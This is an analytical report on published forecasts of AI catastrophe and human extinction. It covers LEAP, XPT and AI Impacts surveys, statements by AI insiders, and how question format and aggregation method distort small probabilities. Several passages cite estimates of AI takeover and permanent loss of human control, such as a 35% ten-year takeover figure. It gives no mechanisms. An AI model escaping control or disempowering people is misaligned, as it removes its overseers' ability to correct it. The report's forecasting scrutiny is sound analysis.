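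Superforecasters were therefore more worried than experts about the small event and less worried about the large one. They don't seem to doubt that AI will do serious harm, and they disagree with experts more about whether that harm would grow to the size of the large event. A $100 billion loss, which LEAP treats as a lesser event, was enough to count as "catastrophic" in the Delphi study described earlier.

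LEAP does not appear to have asked about extinction itself in any of its first ten waves. The ninth wave was the one about major risks, and the tenth was about longer lives and greater wealth, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes. Connacher Murphy, the first author of LEAP's white paper, explained in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* that the institute tends to study risk in separate projects, with respondents who know the particular risk well.

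The catastrophe figures still set an upper limit on the probability of extinction directly caused by AI by 2030, because extinction would require such a catastrophe first. If the experts are consistent, at least half of them must put the probability of extinction at 0.3% or less. Applying the 2022 shares to the 2026 medians would give about 0.02% for experts and 0.001% for superforecasters, but this is only a guess, because the shares could easily have changed in four years.

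In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. The median forecast from four leading models was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' figures. The models' forecasting record is a reason to take these forecasts seriously, but the models were probably trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

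In announcing these forecasts, the institute compared the experts' figures for a 10% catastrophe with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it mistakenly attributed to Amodei. His 25% was for things going "really, really badly".

Some critics reject forecasting for risks like these. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in October 2026, argues that such probabilities don't come from any validated model or method, and that policymakers treat them as if they did. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, nonetheless advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. The two positions are compatible because some of LEAP's forecasts can be checked within a few years. For example, its experts expect AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030. If that forecast proves accurate, it will be some evidence of the panel's good judgement,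 but little evidence that its 0.3% estimate is right.

### From 2022 to 2026

Since XPT and LEAP used the same threshold for a catastrophe, it is tempting to read their medians as a trend.

| Median for an AI catastrophe | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
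| Experts, by 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 12% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though nearly half the time to the deadline had passed, while their figure for 2100 changed far less proportionally. Perhaps they came to expect danger sooner without thinking the century as a whole much more dangerous. However, the 2100 figure changed more in absolute terms, by 0.27 percentage points against 0.09, and the rise for 2030 is striking mainly because the starting figure was so low. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a few forecasters switching from 0.01% to 0.1% could raise the median tenfold.

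The two groups of superforecasters had different members, which could explain part of the change. Responses within LEAP are better evidence of a real shift. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the most common view among LEAP's superforecasters went from AI being a "technology of the decade" in the first wave to a "technology of the century" by the eighth. But that question was about how much AI will matter, and someone can come to see AI as more important without seeing it as more dangerous.

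The comparison is even weaker for the experts, so the fall in their medians at every date doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022. XPT had about 30 AI experts, who had volunteered to spend months arguing about catastrophe, while LEAP's 339 experts include economists and policy specialists. The mix of professions may not matter much, since LEAP's first three waves found hardly any differences between them, although those waves covered AI's progress and effects. How the institute recruited people probably matters more, because many of XPT's experts had links to effective altruism.

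The wording could also have affected the answers. Some XPT participants were thinking of a nuclear war involving AI when they explained their forecasts, and LEAP's word "directly" might exclude such a war. A narrower question should produce lower forecasts, which might explain some of the fall among experts but can't explain the rise among superforecasters.

### The question LEAP misreported

LEAP's first report, published in 2025, attributes to the average expert a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the experts had not given those probabilities. The 23% figure is therefore not the good match it appears to be for the limit of about 24% on the chance of rapid progress.

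LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of its own panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a predicted share of a vote, which can be very different from a probability. Take two invented panelists:

- Carla gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average expectation is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.
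- Dev thinks rapid progress is almost impossible, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens, because they are enthusiasts. He answers 25%.

Carla and Dev give nearly the same answer even though they disagree completely about AI. Nobody can infer from the published 23% what the experts believed about rapid progress, so it would be wrong to multiply that figure by the 1% risk in the ninth wave's rapid scenario.

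LEAP asked the question this way because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count its panelists' votes. Like reciprocal scoring, the question replaces an outcome that is hard to judge with other people's opinions, which are easier to measure.

EA Forum readers spotted the mistake in November 2025. They first objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", since a panelist can choose the closest of three scenarios without thinking that any of them came true. Murphy agreed to add the qualification. The readers then pointed out that the numbers weren't probabilities, and the institute corrected both the report and its forum post. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

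The error doesn't affect the ninth wave's catastrophe questions, which asked for probabilities directly. The eighth wave's question about artificial general intelligence also asked for a probability, but it was the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, rather than the probability that it will exist by then.

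## What do AI researchers and company insiders say, and what were they asked?

LEAP has not asked its panel about extinction, but AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about outcomes on that scale in every round of ESPAI since 2016. The results, often cited as a 5% or 10% chance that AI kills everyone, also cover outcomes other than extinction and are not estimates for 2030. Most estimates for the next ten years come from public statements by individuals, many of them current or former employees of AI companies.

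### The 2023 questions

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause and the deadline varied.

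| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%.

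These answers don't imply a specific probability of extinction by 2030, because the only deadline in the questions was a century away and nobody asked respondents how they would spread the risk over that century. Answers to the third question do imply a loose upper limit. At least half of that group should put extinction by 2030 at 5% or less, which could mean anything from one in a million to 4%.

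The mean answer to the second question was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean answer to the first. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples this large, and in 2022 the same two questions had medians of 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answer clearly depends on the wording.

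For a fourth question, nearly everyone also assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The assumption and the looser description of the outcome should both push the answer up, yet this is the lowest mean of the four. Having to divide up 100% may restrain people who would otherwise give a large number. Grace and colleagues consider the answers to all these questions mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

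Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The wording includes disempowerment because the researchers wanted to cover any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, even if people are still alive. Grace says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers commonly worry more about other things. Extinction and disempowerment may also bring different causes to mind. A respondent thinking of disempowerment might have pictured a gradual loss of influence in which nobody dies.

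### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

On the question with no deadline, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders with no expert consensus to trust.

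The median may have doubled because only a small share of answers changed. As with the superforecasters' medians, answers in round numbers can make a small shift look large. Counting all three wordings together, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, and the published results for 2023 imply that between 44% and 48% did that year. A shift of three to seven percentage points would be enough to double the median.

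Respondents also expected advanced AI sooner than before, with an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042 instead of 2047. They might have expected some of the extinction risk sooner too, but their answers can't show this because none of the extinction questions had a near deadline.

The 2024 median was soon repeated without its qualifications. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who described the typical researcher's view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. The question researchers answered also covered disempowerment, and it did not include the condition that people keep building the technology.

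RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when they could describe their concerns in their own words. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, which asked for a probability. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name disinformation as the main worry, because disinformation is already here. RAI UK also found that a larger group worried about controlling future AI, and some of them might well have given ESPAI a high probability of extinction.

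### Four smaller surveys from 2026

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book event | March | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | None | Median 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
| 103 AI researchers | October | Self-improving AI is a major risk to humanity | Five years | 30.4% "very plausible" |
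| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | November | Extinction or a comparable loss of control | 2050 | Highest answers 60–80% |

The 59 leaders were attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their answers publicly. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would also count, and one respondent had nuclear war in mind.

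Respondents' comments show that they interpreted "disempowerment" very differently. One put the probability of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. These two respondents could give the same probability while expecting very different futures.

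The discussion of the summit results also includes a rare breakdown of a ten-year estimate. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, close to Hubinger's figure. But Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after a takeover, so the chance of extinction within the ten years could be far lower.

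The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The audience answered ESPAI's undated question, but was also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

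Even before Soares spoke, the audience's median was about ten times the 2023 median for AI researchers. The most likely reason is self-selection, since people who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are not a random sample of the public, or even of people at Harvard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and add that the new instruction may have raised the answers. The format may have mattered too, because the audience chose from seven ranges, with "under 5%" the lowest and 40–60% in the middle, and people unsure of their opinion may have assumed that the middle range was a normal answer.

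The event mostly changed newcomers' estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight didn't change theirs. Ten people are too few to show much about experts, but the newcomers' answers evidently depended a good deal on what they had heard in the past hour.

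The October survey is the only one of the four with a short horizon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews surveyed researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all.

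None of those answers is a probability of extinction, because a major risk can fall far short of extinction and a plausible risk can still be unlikely. A researcher who thought that self-improving AI had a 1% chance of killing a million people by 2031 could reasonably tick "very plausible". Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents also gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, but it gives no threshold for "catastrophe". The largest group (37.9%) saw people misusing AI as the main danger over the next ten years.

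The Nordic survey, by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, had the nearest deadline of the surveys that mentioned extinction. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to make an estimate. An average would leave out the third group, although its view is also an expert opinion.

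### Insiders who name a date

Several people who work on AI, or used to, made public statements in September and October 2026 that sound similar but differ a great deal when written out in full.

| | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | None given ("could") |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
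| Geoffrey Hinton, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, October | Extinction from AI | The next few decades | None stated | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Paul Christiano | Permanent loss of control; most people could die | None | Superintelligence without better alignment | None given |

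Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Williams, who works at OpenAI, appear in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The 70% attributed to Williams is the most alarming number in the table, but it applies only if there is neither regulation nor a slowdown, and it can't be interpreted without knowing how likely Williams thinks that is. Someone who gave the same 70% but saw a 90% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and no danger if either came, would have an overall figure of only 7%.

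Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September. In the statement that Axios quotes, Christiano expects humans to lose control permanently if somebody builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" as a result. Someone with this view could give a high answer to ESPAI because of the risk of disempowerment, even if they thought literal extinction unlikely.

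Hubinger's figure is the clearest short-horizon estimate of the seven because it has a number, a deadline and an unambiguous event. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying the worry is superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. His forecast therefore depends heavily on how soon that happens, but he did not publish a separate probability for it.

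Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on machine learning, was responding to a 10% figure that his interviewer suggested. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Victoria Derbyshire asked him on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September whether AI was more than 10% likely to wipe out humanity in the next ten years, and he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He might have replied the same way to 5% or 20%. But he called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk is as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. His answer is good evidence that he rejects the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million, but weaker evidence that he would have chosen 10% himself.

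In the same interview, Hinton said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). Yet about a month later, he told the Guardian that the risk was 10–20% over the next few decades, as DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports. Both figures can be right. If the risk is 10% over ten years and 20% over thirty, half of the thirty-year risk falls in the first ten years. If it is 10% over both periods, the second and third decades add no risk, which would be strange to believe. He may have used a familiar range without adjusting it for the deadline.

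Journalists have mixed these statements up. Shendruk's "by 2030" in effect attached Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's probability, a forecast neither had made. 凤凰网 kept the ten years but credited the 10% to Coxon. International Business Times Australia reported that Amodei's 10–25% is for a civilisational catastrophe and that Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, but it still described their figures, along with Hinton's and Hubinger's, as "different numbers on the same claim".

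### Gut feelings and decisions

Hinton said on CNN that people who estimate these probabilities are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling", according to International Business Times Australia.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that he isn't predicting anything. He wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compares the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

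That is a reasonable way to use a number in conversation, but it makes the number less useful to a forecaster. People would also refuse that car at 5% or 20%, so Hinton's 10% can't help anyone choose between those figures, though it still conflicts with one thousands of times smaller.

Heidy Khlaaf's objection that claims like these must be possible to disprove applies to all the insiders' figures and to the surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to a similar criticism by arguing that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the harm it will do. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace adds that surveys can disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, even if every estimate in them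 is inaccurate.

Grace's reply is persuasive about whether to pay attention to the risk, but it doesn't make the numbers testable. Grace advises treating them as rough estimates that often call for dedicated analysis more than for action on the exact figure. The reply works better for a large survey than for one person's post, because errors partly cancel out when many people guess. But the large survey has no short-horizon question, and the figures for short horizons such as 2030 come from a handful of individuals.

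### Who answers, who gets quoted and who joins

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions because many of them seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

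Grace doubts that this happened often. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious cause to promote, and their median was also 5%. Committed worriers therefore probably didn't produce the 5%, but this doesn't show what people like Dietterich would have answered.

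Some of the selection works in the opposite direction, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. In the 2024 round, people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from, according to Portfolio.

Selection effects are stronger in public statements. A researcher who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years makes headlines around the world, while one who thinks the chance is 0.1% usually doesn't. Many sceptics don't give a number. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is a bigger danger, but that argument can't be listed as a percentage. Lists of public estimates therefore overrepresent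 people who are both worried and willing to give a number.

Kauk put ESPAI's undated question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' 0–70%. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

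Company insiders are also self-selected. Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости*, which summarises a Business Insider article, explains that AI researchers often come from universities and want to do good, so a company like Anthropic recruits them by telling them that the technology is dangerous and their help is needed. People who find that convincing are more likely to make dire forecasts. Samuel Marks, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen more, or because many of them joined early, when worry about AI was a main reason to join.

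Career choice could lower the estimates of AI researchers in general, as Kestin and Soares suggest, because someone who believed that advanced AI would probably kill everyone might prefer not to help build it. Financial interests can also lower the estimates of people outside the labs. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, dismissed the insiders' fears as complete nonsense shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

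## Can people report very small probabilities?

Surveys and tournaments require people to put a number on their feeling that something is very unlikely. An experiment with members of the public suggests that many find this hard. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked about extinction from AI, the median answer from the same group fell by a factor of 600,000. That drop is larger than the gap between the superforecasters' median for 2030 and Hubinger's figure.

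### One question in two formats

Alongside XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, asking them to estimate the same risks as percentages. The graduates' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts'.

The institute then asked the same people again in a different format, as its research director, Ezra Karger, confirms in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). This time, respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning kills a given person over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

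| Median for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the form of the answer and the examples both changed, and people were answering for a second time. Some may have taken the new form as a hint that their first answer was too high. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give one group the rare examples as percentages (lightning would be about 0.0003%) and another group the "1 in X" form with only everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

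### Does "5%" mean something much smaller?

One explanation is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks human extinction from AI is extremely unlikely but not impossible picks a number that looks small in that range, such as 2% or 5%. People see "1 in X" odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, so someone with the same opinion answers one in several million when asked in that format.

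If experts do this too, even a much weaker effect would matter. Dividing their answers by 1,000 would turn the AI experts' 3% for 2100 into 0.003%, and ESPAI's 5% into 0.005%. Karger said that, as of 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

Katja Grace replies to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. Even if it is real, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable. A respondent who thinks the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. It is also hard to explain away the higher answers this way, since nobody types 50% to mean a minuscule risk. And if examples of rare events lastingly changed people's minds, those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have met such examples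 and lowered their estimates. But their estimates are similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who have thought less about the subject.

The argument about typing 0 or 1 works only for people who have a number in mind before they read the question. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as someone who may not have had one. Karger recalls that on a New York Times podcast, Khan said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction but, when pressed on whether the chance was zero, put it at maybe 15%. She was presumably not rounding up from an estimate like one in a million, and if she had no prior estimate, 15% may have sounded to her like "low, but not zero".

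Grace's argument about the higher answers is stronger, although it supports the mean better than the median. Even if everyone in the lower half of the 2024 answers to ESPAI's undated question had meant zero, the mean would drop only from 18.3% to about 15.5%, because their answers add little to it. But the median of 10% would fall below 1% if about a quarter of the researchers had answered between 1% and 10% when they meant less than 1%, since another quarter answered 1% or less.

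The comparison by amount of thought is weaker evidence, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, similarly found the least concern among those who knew least about AI safety. This could be because knowledge raises concern or because concerned people learn more. Still, if the format had produced the 5%, it should have inflated the answers of people without a settled opinion most of all, but their median was no higher than anyone else's.

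The effect could also be smaller among XPT's participants, because they had months to consider their forecasts and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. On questions that have since resolved, the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That gap is comparable to the one between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But participants who were more accurate on those questions may still give unsteady forecasts of extinction.

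Percentage boxes also don't prevent people from giving tiny answers. When members of the public answered in percentages, their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, so many of the people whose answers for 2100 look inflated were willing to enter very small numbers for a nearer date.

### Do the examples pull answers down?

The second set of answers could be wrong in the other direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in a further round, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have had no feeling for the numbers, or may only have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me". Either way, their answer depended on what the institute had put on the list.

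Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger mentioned the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because stings and lightning are comparable risks. For someone estimating the risk of extinction from AI, the lightning figure gives a sense of scale but no information about the risk itself.

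The "1 in X" wording may itself affect answers. In experiments on health risks, people perceive a chance written as "1 in X" as larger than the same chance written with bigger numbers, for example "1 in 13" compared with "10 in 130". People may therefore need a very large X for their answer to feel small enough.

The public's second answers look much too low, though the first ones may be much too high. If the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, and the risk stayed at that rate, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. XPT's superforecasters put the risk from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000.

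Researchers can test different ways of asking for small probabilities on rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from falling fridges. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. After the team had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. The team does not appear to have published the results. A format that works for these events might still fail for extinction, which has no known frequency.

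### Habits that distort small numbers

Psychologists have found that people err in both directions when judging very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the institute, says that people usually underweight very unlikely events or treat them as impossible. But *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites a long line of research in which people overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 100%. Both could be true if people ignore a remote danger until somebody asks about it. A survey question about extinction makes them consider it, so overestimation seems more likely there.

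The same work describes an end-of-scale effect. If the right answer is 0.1%, a forecaster can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points but too high by almost 100, so even random errors would tend to make the average answer too high.

Rounding also distorts probabilities more when they are near zero. Rounding 43% to 40% hardly matters, but someone who believes 0.2% and wants to give a whole number must choose between 0% and 1%, which is five times their estimate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found that scales with finer distinctions improve forecasts of geopolitical events. This supports letting people enter fractions of a percent, though it doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.001% from 0.0001%.

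Karger suspects that most people have little sense of the differences between very small probabilities because events that rare hardly ever come up in daily life. One in a thousand is about the chance of flipping ten heads in a row, and one in a million is about the chance of flipping twenty. A forecaster can also reach one in a million by imagining six steps to extinction and giving each a 10% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. But if each step should be 20%, the final estimate is 64 times too low.

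Some people say 50% when they mean "no idea". If one respondent in ten does this and the other nine say 1%, the median is still 1%, but the mean is 5.9%, and 5 points of that come from people who didn't intend to express an opinion.

People often give the separate ways an event could happen a higher total probability than they give the event itself. Someone who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 3% might, if shown ten separate ways it could happen, give each one 1%, for a total of 10%. A detailed list of scenarios can therefore raise an estimate without adding any evidence, although it can also remind people of dangers they had overlooked.

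XPT's forecasts show no clear sign of this last error. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converted the participants' forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks. The means were 0.120% for AI, 0.021% for nuclear weapons and 0.008% for natural causes other than disease. These add up to 0.149%, while the mean for extinction from any cause was 0.165%. The difference, about a tenth of the total, is left for everything else, including engineered diseases, which the main tournament left out because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

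### Median, mean and geometric mean

Even if every forecaster reports a belief perfectly, the headline figure depends on the method used to combine the answers. Suppose five people give 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 0.1%, the mean is 4.2%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is about 0.07%. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which would give about 0.08% here.

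The three summaries react to different changes in the answers:

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.07% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 40% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 0.08% |
| The lowest falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| The lowest becomes exactly zero | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0 |
| The lowest becomes zero and the analyst drops it | 0.55% | 5.3% | 0.38% |

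Careless or extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it is a poor guide to how much a risk matters, because it would stay the same even if the most worried respondent changed their answer to 99%.

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the five people is right but has no idea which. Giving each a one-in-five chance of being right produces an overall probability of 4.2%. This is also the natural figure for calculating expected deaths. However, about 95% of it comes from one person's answer, so anyone who uses the mean should have a reason to take that person as seriously as the others.

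The geometric mean instead suits a case where all five people have much the same evidence and each is wrong by a random factor, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Multiplying the answers lets these errors cancel out. But the result depends heavily on the smallest numbers, which people seem least able to report. In the table, changing a single answer from one in a million to one in a billion cuts the group's figure by three quarters, and few people could explain why they chose one of those numbers over the other.

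The choice between ratios and percentage points also affects whether two groups seem to agree. Karger mentions an XPT question on which the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5 during the tournament, while the experts' figure remained roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

### Zeros and the real spread

A forecaster who answers exactly zero is claiming that extinction is impossible, which is hard to defend unless the event is logically impossible. In XPT, 7 of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo supposes that these people meant "astronomically low" and excludes their forecasts.

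Leaving out the zeros keeps the geometric mean from being zero, but it removes the most sceptical people from the group. As the table shows, a forecaster who lowers their estimate from one in a million to zero can then raise the group's figure fivefold. An analyst could instead replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. With XPT's share of zeros, using one in a quadrillion rather than one in a billion would nearly halve the geometric mean. The median avoids the problem because it only requires putting the answers in order, and zeros can go at the bottom.

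Among the 156 forecasts above zero, the median yearly risk of AI extinction was 0.0129%, the mean 0.120% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean, but individual forecasts differ far more. Converted back into a total risk by 2100, the middle 90% of those forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest about 92%.

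Disagreement was even wider for 2030. The AI experts' answers spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, so their median of 0.02% is a poor guide to what any one of them believed.

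## Can a tiny figure for 2030 and a large one for 2100 both be right?

The superforecasters in XPT put extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The second probability was 3,800 times as large as the first, although its deadline was less than ten times as far away. A person can consistently hold both views if they think nearly all the danger will come after 2030.

### From yearly risk to cumulative risk

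Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. The cumulative probability of extinction by a deadline T is then

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The chance of surviving until the deadline is the exponential of minus the sum of the yearly hazards, and the chance of extinction is 1 minus that. A hazard of 1% a year for ten years adds up to 0.1, which gives an extinction probability of 9.5% rather than 10%, because humanity can die out only once. When the total is less than a few percent, simple addition is close enough.

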